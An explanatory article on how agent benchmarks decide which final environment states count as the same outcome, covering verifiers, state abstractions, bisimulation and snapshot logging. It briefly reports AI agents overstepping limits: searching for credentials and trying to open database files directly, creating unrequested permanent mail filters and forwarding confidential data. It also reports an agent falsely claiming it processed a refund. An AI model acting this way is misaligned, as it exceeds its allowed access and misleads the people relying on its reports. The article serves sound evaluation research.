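# Defining which final states count as the same outcome in agent tasks

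## Why correct runs of one task end in different states

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting on some part of the world, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. It consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, searching flights or sending an email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The agent's environment is everything it can act on, such as database rows, files and messages.

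Evaluators measure how good an agent is by giving it tasks in an environment they control. A run is one attempt at one task. It starts from a fixed initial state, and the agent calls its tools until it stops. The final state is whatever the environment contains at that point. A verifier, which may be a program or a judge, takes the initial and final states, and sometimes the record of the agent's actions, and returns pass or fail. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with their verifiers. The vocabulary is not settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses "trial" for a run, "grader" for a verifier and "outcome" for the final state.

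If the same agent does the same task correctly twice, the two final states will still rarely match exactly. One cause is the model, which samples its text from a probability distribution and so may pick a different search term or tool the second time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks whose databases respond deterministically, so that only the sampled messages of the agent and a simulated customer can vary. Even so, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but had only about a 25% chance of solving a task eight times out of eight. The rest of the variation comes from the environment, since real software stamps records with the current time, generates new identification numbers and leaves log files behind.

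Many sequences of actions lead to the same result, so many benchmark designers have chosen not to check an agent's actions against a list of correct ones. An agent may look up the customer before the order or after it, and may read ten records where another agent reads two. Anthropic's engineers tried checking the exact order of tool calls and found the checks brittle, since agents regularly came up with valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to compare final states. A task counts as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to a target state produced by a known correct sequence of tool calls.

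The agent's own report is poor evidence as well. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Banerjee describes an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund. The conversation looks perfect, but the agent never called the refund tool and the invoice is still open.

Grading only the final state can miss mistakes made along the way. In τ-bench, an agent can return a customer's order without getting the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires and still pass, so Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. The result can also depend on when the state is graded. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed actions with delayed effects and found that the verdict when the run stopped differed from the verdict after all the effects had settled. These are good reasons to check more than one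 snapshot, and sometimes the action record too, but the extra checks don't settle what "equivalent" means in the definition above, which is most of the difficulty.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software testers faced a related problem long before language models existed. To test a program, they need an oracle, which is a means of telling right output from wrong. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing, for a given input, the correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour. This is easy for a sorting routine. For an agent that books travel, someone has to go through the flights, fares and rules for each task before they can write down even one correct final state. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language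 Models*, add that many tasks for language models, including agent planning, have several acceptable outputs.

Metamorphic testing is a way around the problem. The tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks whether the two outcomes have the expected relation, called the metamorphic relation. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester learns this without working out the correct label for either sentence. The idea dates from a 1998 report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), which stressed that the approach does not assume an oracle. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and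 Terragni, 2025) reports a case in which GPT-4 changed its answer about whether one sentence follows from another after a paraphrase. Cho and colleagues also checked 937 violations by hand and found that many were false alarms.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies metamorphic testing to agents. An evaluator rewords the request, for instance by writing "tomorrow" in place of the date, and the agent should reach an equivalent end state, whatever tools it calls. An ordinary check compares the final state with a reference state produced by a known correct solution, whereas a metamorphic test compares two final states, and the evaluator need not know whether either is right. Both kinds of test need a rule for what counts as the same outcome, and exact equality is too strict for both.

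### A flight for Ana

An invented task shows what a rule for matching final states must handle. The agent must book Ana a refundable flight from Oslo to Rome on 12 May for at most €300 and save the itinerary as trip.txt. The environment contains an airline's reservation system, Ana's payment card, her mailbox and a folder of files. Two flights, F1 and F2, meet every condition, and the reference solution happens to book F1. Eight end states are worth distinguishing.

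| End state | What the environment contains when the run stops |
|---|---|
| (a) | The reference state: a refundable booking for Ana on F1, and trip.txt with the itinerary |
| (b) | As in (a), with another booking number and another timestamp |
| (c) | As in (a), with the files in another order and an extra newline at the end of trip.txt |
| (d) | As in (a), plus a log file that one of the tools left in the folder |
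| (e) | A booking for Ana on F2, and a trip.txt that matches it |
| (f) | As in (a), plus a cancelled booking on F2 and a €40 cancellation fee, because the agent booked F2 first and then changed course |
| (g) | As in (a), plus an email about the trip to Ana's manager, which nobody requested |
| (h) | A booking on F1 under the wrong name |

The new booking number, the reordered files and the leftover log are **incidental differences**, meaning that nobody who gave the agent this task would care about them. The agent could not have reproduced the booking number, because the airline's software assigns it. Incidental differences can still cause grading problems. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, partly because the grading penalised the answer "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored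 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to less restrictive scaffolding.

The log file is the least clearly incidental of the three differences. It is harmless in Ana's private folder, but it would be a fault in a shared code repository or if it contained her card number. Whether a difference is incidental depends on the task and on what its author cares about, so you can't tell from the files alone.

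Flight F2 is an **alternative but valid** solution. It gives Ana what she wanted, but its departure time and perhaps its price differ from the reference, so standardizing formats won't make (e) match (a). Yao and colleagues avoided such cases by wording every task so that only one outcome is possible. If the instructions for the simulated customer omit the payment method, for example, the customer may choose differently from run to run, and the databases will then differ. The researchers ran trials and revised the instructions until they saw no remaining ambiguity. Adding "take the cheaper one" to Ana's task would leave one valid outcome, provided that the fares differ. However, this method removes from the benchmark the open choices that are common in ordinary requests.

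Some alternatives are harder to judge than F2. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, Opus 4.5 used a loophole it found in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written. Anthropic's engineers considered the solution better for the customer, but the airline might well disagree.

The €40 fee and the email to the manager are **side effects**, changes the agent made that the task neither required nor allowed. In both cases the right booking exists and the right file is in the folder, but Ana is €40 poorer, or her manager knows about a trip she may have wanted to keep private. Banerjee gives a business example in which the agent refunds the correct invoice but also modifies another customer's record. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business workflows, describes an evaluator that compares the whole backend with a target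 state for each task, so it detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects as well as wrong values.

The detour through F2 is visible only because it changed the final state. If the airline had cancelled the booking free of charge and deleted the record, the final state would equal (a), and comparing final states could not reveal the detour. Missing it would be fine for most purposes, but not if Ana had told the agent to check with her before every booking.

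The wrong name is a **plain error**. The flight, date and price are right, but Ana cannot board. State (h) can differ from the reference only in the passenger's name, while (b) differs in two fields and (e) in many, yet (b) and (e) are both correct. Counting the differences between two states, or measuring how similar they look, therefore can't show whether they are the same outcome.

### False acceptance and false rejection

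A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong or harmful final state, and a false rejection when it fails a legitimate one. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reports three false acceptances and six false rejections among saved states of file-system tasks. False rejections make an agent look worse than it is, as happened with the CORE-Bench score, and false acceptances make it look better. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because those tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse, and a proper refusal leaves the database unchanged.

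A verifier can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, or every false rejection by accepting everything, so a useful test of verifiers has to contain both good and bad final states. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers of web agents, includes a set of 452 successes and 104 failures.

Four rules for Ana's task, from strict to loose, show how the errors move.

| Rule for "same outcome" | Accepted states | False rejections | False acceptances |
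|---|---|---|---|
| Every byte equals the reference state | (a) | (b), (c), (d), (e) | none |
| Equal to the reference state after removal of booking numbers, timestamps, file order, trailing newlines and log files | (a) to (d) | (e) | none |
| Some booking for Ana meets all the conditions, and trip.txt matches it | (a) to (g) | none | (f), (g) |
| Some booking exists for that route and date, and there is a file called trip.txt | (a) to (h) | none | (f), (g), (h) |

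Each rule accepts everything that the rule above it accepts, so further down the table false rejections can only fall or stay level, and false acceptances can only rise or stay level. Whether a looser rule is better depends on which states it adds. Moving from exact bytes to cleaned-up states adds three states, all correct, but the eight states are a small sample. The booking number probably appears in trip.txt too, and a rule that deletes it everywhere will also accept an itinerary with somebody else's booking number. Moving to a list of conditions adds flight F2, and with it the cancellation fee and the email, because the conditions cover only the booking and the file.

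A rule can also wrongly reject some final states and wrongly accept others. The travel verifier in Gupta's benchmark checks that the reservation on a given flight has the status "confirmed" and carries the expected passenger's name. If F1 were the given flight in Ana's task, that check would catch the wrong name, but it would also reject the good booking on F2 and accept both the fee and the email.

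This suggests that a verifier can be lenient about which booking satisfies the request and strict about everything else that changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks that compare states. They say the correct answers should include every state that a successful agent can reach, and the comparison should also cover parts of the environment unrelated to the task. On Ana's task, such a verifier would accept F2 and reject the fee and the email. It would also reject the stray log file, unless someone had put log files on the list of permitted changes.

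## Equivalence classes, acceptable sets and state abstractions

A verifier for Ana's task has to decide whether a final state is good enough. An evaluator may also want to know whether two final states are the same outcome. These questions are hard to tell apart when a task has only one right outcome. Ana's task has two good flights, F1 and F2, so two final states can both be good enough and still be different outcomes.

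### The acceptable set

The state space S is the set of all states the environment could be in. Each element of S is a complete description of the airline's reservation system, Ana's card account, her mailbox and her folder. S is too large to list, but the definitions don't require a list. A run starts in an initial state s₀ and ends in a final state s. The acceptable set A(s₀) contains every final state that counts as success for the task when the run starts in s₀.

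A verifier needs the initial state as well as the final one, because the same final state can be a success after one start and a failure after another. Suppose Ana's sent folder ends up with an email to her manager about the trip. If Ana wrote it last week, the agent did nothing wrong. If the folder was empty when the run began, the agent sent the email, as in (g).

A verifier accepts a different set of final states, V(s₀). Its false acceptances are the states in V(s₀) but not in A(s₀), and its false rejections are the states in A(s₀) but not in V(s₀). Nobody has written A(s₀) down. The task writer has a request in ordinary language and opinions about particular cases, and people sometimes disagree about a case, as they might over the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in the airline's policy.

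### Equivalence relations and abstractions

A rule for "same outcome" is an equivalence relation if it is reflexive (every state matches itself), symmetric (if s matches t, then t matches s) and transitive (if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u). Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2019) on equality between objects in a program justify these properties by the confusion that would follow without them. The reason is firmer for grading, because together the properties divide S into equivalence classes, so that each state belongs to exactly one class and two states match if and only if they share a class.

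The easiest way to get such a relation is to write a state abstraction, a function φ that keeps the parts of a state that matter and drops the rest. For Ana's task, φ(s) could consist of:

- her bookings, each with flight, date, passenger, fare type and status
- the charges on her card
- the messages in her sent folder
- the text of trip.txt, without trailing newlines and with a placeholder where the booking number stood.

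We write s ~ t, read "s is equivalent to t", exactly when φ(s) = φ(t). This is always an equivalence relation because equality is one, so the author of φ doesn't have to prove transitivity separately. Conversely, any equivalence relation is produced by the abstraction that maps each state to its equivalence class. Different abstractions can produce the same relation, for instance if one gives prices in euros and the other in cents. The choice between them affects only how convenient the outputs are to compare, which is a question about canonical forms.

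### The consistency condition

A relation is safe for grading only if no class contains both good and bad states. This means A(s₀), the set of good states, must be a union of whole classes.

If φ drops the passenger's name, it gives the same result for the reference state (a) and for (h), the booking under the wrong name. A verifier that works from φ(s) must then return the same verdict for both. If it passes them, it falsely accepts (h), and if it fails them, it falsely rejects (a). Better downstream code or a better judge can't fix this, because the name is gone. A comparison of two runs would also wrongly report the same outcome for a run after which Ana flies and one after which she is stuck at the gate.

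When the condition holds, comparison with a correct reference state r produces no false acceptances, because it accepts exactly the class of r, and that whole class lies inside A(s₀). It may produce many false rejections, because it rejects acceptable states in other classes, such as the booking on F2.

A benchmark that uses one relation for all its tasks needs the condition to hold for each of them. Ignoring file order is harmless in Ana's folder, but in a task that asks the agent to put a playlist in order, it would let wrong orders pass. The condition also applies to a shared mask, which is a list of fields or paths that the comparison ignores. If the mask covers log files, the benchmark can't grade a request to delete old logs.

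### From identical states to the same verdict

Some relations draw more distinctions than others. *Bridging State and History Representations*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning, gives the standard definition: one abstraction is at least as fine as another if any two inputs that match under the first also match under the second. The finest relation is identity, under which a state matches only itself. The slides from the University of Washington likewise note that, for objects in memory, a relation that equates each object only with itself cannot get smaller without breaking reflexivity.

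At the other extreme, a relation could put every state into one class, but it would then violate the consistency condition for any task that an agent can both pass and fail. The coarsest relation that satisfies the condition is "same verdict", which has two classes, A(s₀) and all other states. A relation satisfies the condition exactly when it is at least as fine as "same verdict".

Three of Ana's end states illustrate the order: the reference state (a), state (b) with a different booking number and timestamp, and state (e) with the booking on F2.

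| Relation | How it groups (a), (b) and (e) |
|---|---|
| Identical states | (a) alone, (b) alone, (e) alone |
| Same outcome, by the abstraction φ above | (a) with (b), (e) alone |
| Same verdict | (a), (b) and (e) together |

"Both acceptable" is therefore a weaker claim than "same outcome". If F1 leaves at seven in the morning and F2 at six in the evening, Ana may be content with either, but her day will differ depending on which she takes. The verdict is enough for an evaluator to calculate a success rate, but checking whether an agent does the same thing every time requires the middle relation.

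Gupta's formula treats two end states as equivalent whenever the verifier gives them the same verdict, which is the coarsest choice. This makes all failures equivalent, so the end state with the unrequested email (g) is equivalent to the one with the wrong name (h) if the verifier catches both errors.

Sometimes neither of two relations is finer than the other, as when one ignores only timestamps and the other ignores only file order. Requiring a match under both gives a new equivalence relation, finer than either. Accepting a match under at least one usually doesn't give an equivalence relation. Take a state x that differs from (a) only in file order, and a state y that differs from x only in timestamps. Then (a) matches x and x matches y, but (a) and y differ in both respects and match under neither rule. Evaluators who keep adding exceptions to a comparison can easily create this problem.

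### Why a margin is not an equivalence

Numerical margins break transitivity too. Suppose the agent also orders Ana a taxi, and the evaluator treats two pick-up times as the same if they are at most five minutes apart. Then 10:00 matches 10:04 and 10:04 matches 10:08, but 10:00 does not match 10:08. No abstraction can reproduce this rule, because it would have to give 10:00 and 10:08 the same value as 10:04 but different values from each other. Forcing transitivity by merging all matching pairs is worse, because thirty four-minute steps connect 10:00 to noon, and further steps would make every time of day equivalent.

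One repair is to use fixed buckets, such as five-minute blocks of the clock, and count two times as the same if they fall in the same block. This is a true equivalence relation, but the edges are arbitrary. The times 10:04 and 10:05 land in different blocks although they are a minute apart. If pick-up times are spread evenly over the clock, an edge separates one in five pairs of times a minute apart. Hour-long blocks reduce this to one in sixty, but they also count 10:00 and 10:59 as the same. Rounding has the same weakness. The CORE-Bench answers 96.12 and 96.124991 agree after rounding to two decimals, but 96.125001 becomes 96.13, although it is only 0.00001 larger than the second answer.

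The other repair is to compare every run with one reference. With a five-minute margin and a reference of 10:04, all times from 9:59 to 10:09 pass. This doesn't require transitivity, because the evaluator never compares two runs with each other. Two passing times can be ten minutes apart, twice the margin. The result also depends on which reference is chosen, so 10:08 passes against 10:04 but fails against 10:00.

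For a pass-or-fail verdict, the single reference is usually the better repair, provided the task itself names the target time. The margin is then part of the definition of A(s₀). But a single reference doesn't divide outcomes into classes, so an evaluator who wants to count the different outcomes of twenty runs needs buckets or some other partition.

### Same final state or same change

A state diff lists the insertions, deletions and updates between the initial and the final state. If two runs start from the same state s₀, comparing their complete diffs gives the same result as comparing their complete final states, because s₀ and the diff together determine the final state. If the runs start from different states, the two comparisons can give different results.

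Suppose Ana has no booking at the start of one run, but at the start of another she already has a seat on F1 because a colleague booked it. An agent that checks first and then makes sure she has exactly one booking produces the same final state in both runs, inserting a booking only in the first. An agent that books without checking makes the same change in both runs, so Ana ends up with two seats in the second. The careful agent correctly handles "Make sure Ana is on a flight to Rome", which is a request for a final state, whereas "Book one more seat" is a request for a change.

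To cover such cases, φ has to take the pair (s₀, s) as input, and it can treat different parts of the environment differently. It should probably use the final state of Ana's bookings but only the change in her mailbox, because the agent did not send the old messages to her manager.

### Differences that a later action could reveal

Nothing so far determines which fields φ should keep. The most principled test comes from programming, where a difference matters if some later query or action could reveal it. Grossman (2019), in *Lecture 12 Equivalence*, asks whether an external client can detect that someone rewrote a piece of code.

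*Reading 9* (2026), from an MIT course on software construction, distinguishes observational from behavioural equality for objects that can change. Two objects are observationally equal if no query can tell them apart now. They are behaviourally equal if no query could tell them apart after further changes either. Final states need behavioural equality because people go on to use them. For example, two bookings may look the same on the itinerary page even though only one would be refunded if the traveller cancelled.

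Let O be a set of permitted tests, each a possibly empty series of actions followed by a query. Two states are observationally equivalent, in the wider sense that includes later actions, if every test in O gives the same result from both, or the same probabilities when results are partly random. This is an equivalence relation, since φ(s) can be the list of all the test results from s. The choice of tests determines how fine the relation is, and adding tests can only make it finer. If the verdict is the only test, all states with the same verdict are equivalent. If there is a query for every byte, only identical states are.

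A difference that matters in this sense need not be a fault: the departure time tells F2 from F1, and both flights are acceptable.

### Bisimulation

Series of actions can be arbitrarily long, so nobody can run every test. Bisimulation gets around this with a condition on single steps. Its usual setting in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, or MDP. This is a model with states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability of moving to each possible next state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) restates the classic definition. An equivalence relation is a bisimulation if, whenever s ~ t, two conditions hold for every action a:

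- r(s, a) = r(t, a)
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every equivalence class C, where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing somewhere in C.

The second condition requires only that the next states belong to the same class, so they can differ in incidental ways. If Ana cancels booking AB123 in one state and booking XY789 in another, the airline's software will issue two different cancellation numbers, but the condition still holds if the resulting states are in the same class. A state with a refundable booking and one with a non-refundable booking fail the condition, because cancelling leads to a refund only in the first.

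Earlier work on transition systems and concurrent processes inspired the version of this idea for MDPs, according to *Realizable Abstractions* (2025). *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a relation that keeps the position and dirtiness of the dishes in a room and ignores the wallpaper.

The definition can only be used to check a relation that somebody has already proposed. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding one. It takes any partition of the states and computes its coarsest homogeneous refinement; roughly, it splits groups only as far as later actions require. Suppose the starting partition groups bookings by what the itinerary page shows and by whether Ana has her money back. The refundable and non-refundable bookings on F1 start in one group, but cancelling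 them leads to different groups, so the algorithm separates them. That split can force another. Two unpaid reservations, one at each fare, may have started in the same group, but paying for them now leads to different groups, so they are separated too. The algorithm stops when no action distinguishes the members of any group.

If the evaluator starts from the partition into acceptable and unacceptable states, the result satisfies the consistency condition and accounts for everything that could happen next, but it contains extra detail. Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh, in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, point out that an agent interested only in certain features will generally have to make some finer distinctions to predict them accurately.

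Exact equality of probabilities is a strict requirement, and researchers have relaxed it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Dean and Givan with clustering states whose rewards and transitions lie within some ε of each other. But like the five-minute margin in the taxi example, this tolerance doesn't determine a unique set of clusters.

An evaluator can rarely run the algorithm on a real reservation system, because nobody has the full table of probabilities. The evaluator can still go through the fields that φ drops and check whether any of them could change the result of an action.

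### How much an abstraction has to keep

Bisimulation preserves more detail than some purposes require. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) grouped earlier proposals into five types of abstraction, which form a hierarchy from fine to coarse. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises them. Most of the types rely on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy (a rule that picks an action in each state).

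| Abstraction | What states in one class have in common | Is the best policy in the abstract model also best in the original? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards and transitions between classes, for every action | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The Q-value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The Q-value of every action, under the best policy | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes |
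| φ_π* | The best action | Not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a small grid world. A state consists of a position (X and Y) and two other variables, Color and Counter. Raising Counter always costs 1, whereas raising Color costs more the higher Color already is. With φ_Q*, their method drops Counter but keeps Color, because Color affects the cost of an available action. With φ_a*, it also drops Color, apparently because the best policy never raises Color. With φ_π*, it keeps only X, and planning with X alone then produces a suboptimal policy.

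The penalty for missing the flight in Ana's booking is similar to Color. Suppose two tickets differ only in this penalty. φ_Q* distinguishes them, but φ_a* treats them as equal if Ana will certainly fly. An evaluator who adopts φ_a* assumes that everyone who uses the final state will act as well as possible. People miss flights, so the finer abstractions are safer for grading agents.

The boundaries at the top of the table vary between papers. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* equates φ_model with bisimulation, while *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that bisimulation can be coarser than φ_model. Their definitions probably differ.

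According to Li and colleagues' theorem, states that are equivalent under φ_model have equal Q-values under every policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample, which matters more for evaluators, in which the policy depends on a detail that the abstraction drops. A superstitious traveller who cancels any booking with 13 in its number would be following such a policy. The number doesn't affect how the airline treats her, but two bookings that differ only in their numbers can now have different futures.

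### Stating who may look

The superstitious traveller is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that almost any difference between final states can affect the result of some later program. A checksum changes with a single newline, a script that opens the first file in a folder depends on file order, and a search for "AB123" finds one booking and misses another. If every possible test counts, only identical states are observationally equivalent, and the evaluator is again comparing bytes.

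The specification therefore has to name the permitted observers, meaning the people and programs whose queries and actions count. This choice also matters in theory. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup compare bisimulation with trace equivalence, under which two states match if any given series of actions produces the same observation probabilities from both. The relationship between the two depends on how much of the state is observable, and on which parts.

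For Ana's task, an evaluator might decide as follows.

| State | A test that tells it from (a) | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| (b) other booking number and timestamp | Search for the exact number in (a) | No |
| (c) other file order, extra newline | Compute a checksum of trip.txt | No |
| (d) leftover log file | List the folder | Depends on who else uses the folder |
| (e) booking on F2 | Read the departure time | Yes, though (e) is acceptable |
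| (f) cancellation fee | Read the card statement | Yes |
| (g) email to the manager | Open the sent folder | Yes |
| (h) wrong name | Check in with Ana's passport | Yes |

A list that is too short is as harmful as one that is too long. If no test covers the sent folder, (g) becomes equivalent to (a), and the consistency condition fails. The evaluator should also write the list before looking at what φ keeps. Otherwise, as *Public Static*, a forum post on abstraction, explains, the permitted questions could be just those the map can answer, and then anything counts as a map of anything.

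The tests also need careful wording. "Is the booking number AB123?" needlessly separates (a) from (b). "Enter the number from trip.txt on the airline's website and see whose booking comes up" gives the same result in both states and still catches an itinerary that contains somebody else's number. φ can safely replace the number with a placeholder only if it first checks that the number in the file belongs to Ana's booking.

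## What must be recorded before end states can be compared

φ can check that the number in trip.txt belongs to Ana's booking only if somebody saved both the file and the airline's table of reservations. If the evaluator's software copied her folder at the end of the run and nothing else, no version of φ can do the check.

An evaluator compares final states using snapshots, which contain whatever its software saved from the environment. Taking a snapshot is already a state abstraction. If ρ(s) is the saved part of state s, every φ must be computed from ρ(s), so two states with the same snapshot always get the same value of φ. The consistency condition can therefore hold for φ only if it holds for ρ.

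It is safer to save too much than too little, because φ can drop a field later, but an unsaved field is lost once the evaluator wipes the environment for the next run. Saving more takes more storage and leaves more incidental differences to remove.

### The layers of an environment

| Layer | How an evaluator can capture it | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Database tables | Copy the database before and after the run | The €40 fee, if the copy omits card charges |
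| File contents | Copy each file, or compute its hash (a short fingerprint of the content) | A wrong itinerary in trip.txt |
| File metadata and permissions | List each file's owner, access rights and timestamps | The agent let every user of the computer read trip.txt |
| Running processes | List them at the end, or log every start and stop | A script that keeps running and rebooks Ana when fares fall |
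| Scheduled jobs and standing rules | Export the job table, mail filters and future calendar entries | A job that emails the itinerary to her manager tomorrow |
| Sent messages | Read the sent folder and the mail server's log | The email to her manager |
| Calls to outside services | Send all traffic through a program that logs each request | An upload of her passport to a visa website |

Real applications are awkward to copy, so evaluators often save a summary of their state. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present 40 personal-assistant tasks that run on real desktop software. To check that an environment starts the same way each time, they rebuild it twice and compare snapshots. Each snapshot contains a hash of all file paths and contents, the calendar for the next 30 days, the names of reminders, the titles of notes and counts of emails under certain labels. These snapshots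 may be enough to compare two fresh set-ups, but as records of what an agent did, they would miss an appointment five weeks ahead, a reminder with the wrong date and a note with the right title but no text.

A hash shows that two files or databases differ but not where, so an evaluator with only the hashes can't tell a new timestamp from a wrong passenger. Either the software has to remove anything that φ should ignore before it computes the hash, or the evaluator has to keep the full copy as well.

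Standing rules are easy to forget to record because they may not have changed anything by the time the run ends. Li, Choe and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to do a one-time mailbox cleanup but created more than 23 permanent filters. A snapshot of the messages alone would not include those filters.

When a task uses an outside service, the evaluator may be able to record only what leaves the agent's environment. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, logs web traffic and, where possible, intercepts the agent's final submission. *AgentCanary* (2026) attaches process events, file changes and network traffic to each tool call. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs the agent's commands in a container without network access, which leaves no outside traffic to record but rules out tasks that need the network.

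### Copying the databases of mock services

Copying a service's state is easiest when the evaluator owns the service. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, each with its own database. Their software saves the databases before each task. Afterwards, a program written for that task checks what changed, such as whether an email went to the right person or a file is in the right folder.

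The snapshot is only as accurate as the mock service's imitation of the real one. If moving a meeting sends invitations in the real calendar but not in the mock one, the unwanted invitations never appear in the database. Li and colleagues compared their mock services with recorded exchanges from real accounts and fixed eleven recurring kinds of bug, including requests that had different side effects in the mock service.

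ClawsBench has 44 tasks. Twenty are ordinary tasks scored from 0 to 1. The other 24 are safety tasks that tempt the agent to do harm, such as forwarding confidential figures. These are scored from −1 to 1, with 0 for doing nothing and negative scores for irreversible harm. Six models from early 2026, tested on the same agent software with full instructions, succeeded in 39% to 63% of runs on the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of runs on the safety tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions. Graders can evidently detect a good deal of harm from database snapshots without any rule about the steps the agent takes.

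Li and colleagues found that some agents searched the system for credentials and tried to open the database files directly. File permissions blocked every such attempt in 7,224 runs. The agents then used the normal tools, completed their tasks and scored 0.9 to 1.0. A blocked attempt changes no table rows, so it appears only in the record of actions. Li and colleagues call the attempts opportunistic rather than adversarial, but whoever runs such an agent would probably still want to know about them.

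### Real state against a description of it

An evaluator could avoid most of this work by letting the agent describe the changes in text. Liang and colleagues tested this by rewriting their tasks so that the agent wrote out the expected updates instead of making them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.78 to 66.71, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.74 to 64.57.

They traced the difference to causes in 23 of the 80 pairs of model and task.

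| Cause | Pairs | Average change in score with text |
|---|---|---|
| The real run failed in execution | 7 | +76.57 |
| The real state lacked or garbled a required change | 13 | +14.05 |
| Other errors | 3 | −2.67 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that grading text overestimates agents. An overestimate is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The seven execution failures add about 6.7 points to the average over all 80 pairs, more than the net difference of 5.9. The 57 pairs without a listed cause must therefore have scored about four points lower on average with text. The main experiment used one run per task, so chance could explain much of that. Liang and colleagues also concede that scores on real applications may reflect permissions and unstable tools as well as the model.

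In one of their cases, Qwen3.5-Plus had to write a briefing on competitors and enter follow-ups in Apple's Calendar and Notes. The briefing was good, but the agent put the appointments in a calendar file and the notes in a text file, leaving both applications empty. A grader who checked only the files might have passed the run, even though the user would never have received a reminder. An evaluator who lets a language model infer the final state from the transcript runs a similar risk.

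### Three violations that an ordinary final state does not reveal

Suppose Ana already has a refundable booking on F1 and only wants the itinerary written to trip.txt. The agent cancels the booking by mistake, gets a full refund and books the same flight again at the same price. Another traveller could have taken the last seat before the agent rebooked. If the airline deletes cancelled records, the tables again show one booking for Ana on F1. The only traces of the cancellation are the new booking number and creation time, which φ ignores as incidental differences.

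Suppose the agent opens a file containing Ana's passwords while looking for her passport number. Reading the file doesn't change its contents. Operating systems can record when a file was last accessed, but many update that time only occasionally, and a backup program may change it too.

In a third run, the agent emails Ana's manager about the trip and then deletes the message from Ana's sent folder. Ana's mailbox looks the same as in (a), but the manager has the email.

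A wider snapshot would record the email, because the message still exists in the manager's mailbox. It wouldn't help with the cancelled booking, because the danger had passed by the time the run ended. The passwords are now in the text the model works from, and perhaps in the logs of the company that hosts it, and few evaluators would count either as part of the environment.

### Recording what happened during the run

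One remedy is to record external effects in an append-only log. Entries can be added but not removed, so an email or booking stays on record even after it is deleted or cancelled. The service that carries out the action should write the log, because an agent that can edit it can also delete the email's entry. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test system that collects the effects of a run from each tool server through a function hidden from the agent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) combines the execution trace with audit logs from the services and a snapshot after the run, and *ClawTrack* (2026) uses such service logs to find unauthorized side effects.

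The verifier then compares pairs (s, ℓ), where ℓ is the log, and two runs that end with identical tables can differ in ℓ. φ must therefore simplify ℓ as well. Otherwise, an agent that looks up the flight before the passenger gets a different outcome from one that looks up the passenger first.

The log must include reads to show that the agent opened the password file. The system in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) logs every access to a resource, as well as tool calls and messages between components. *EnvOS* (2026) separately records that a server delivered a page and that the model received it, and notes that neither event proves that the agent used the information. Reading a secret may itself be a violation, but if a task requires the agent to consult a source, a logged read doesn't prove that the agent took the source into account.

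A second remedy is replay, in which the evaluator starts from a copy of the initial state and applies the successful writes in order. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for office tasks, but its replay ignores reads, so it could not reveal the opened password file. In Ana's case, replay would show the booking gone after the first write and back after the second. *SABER* gets the same information by storing the changes after each command. Replay also tests the log. If the rebuilt final state differs from the saved one, either some change bypassed the log or the environment is not deterministic.

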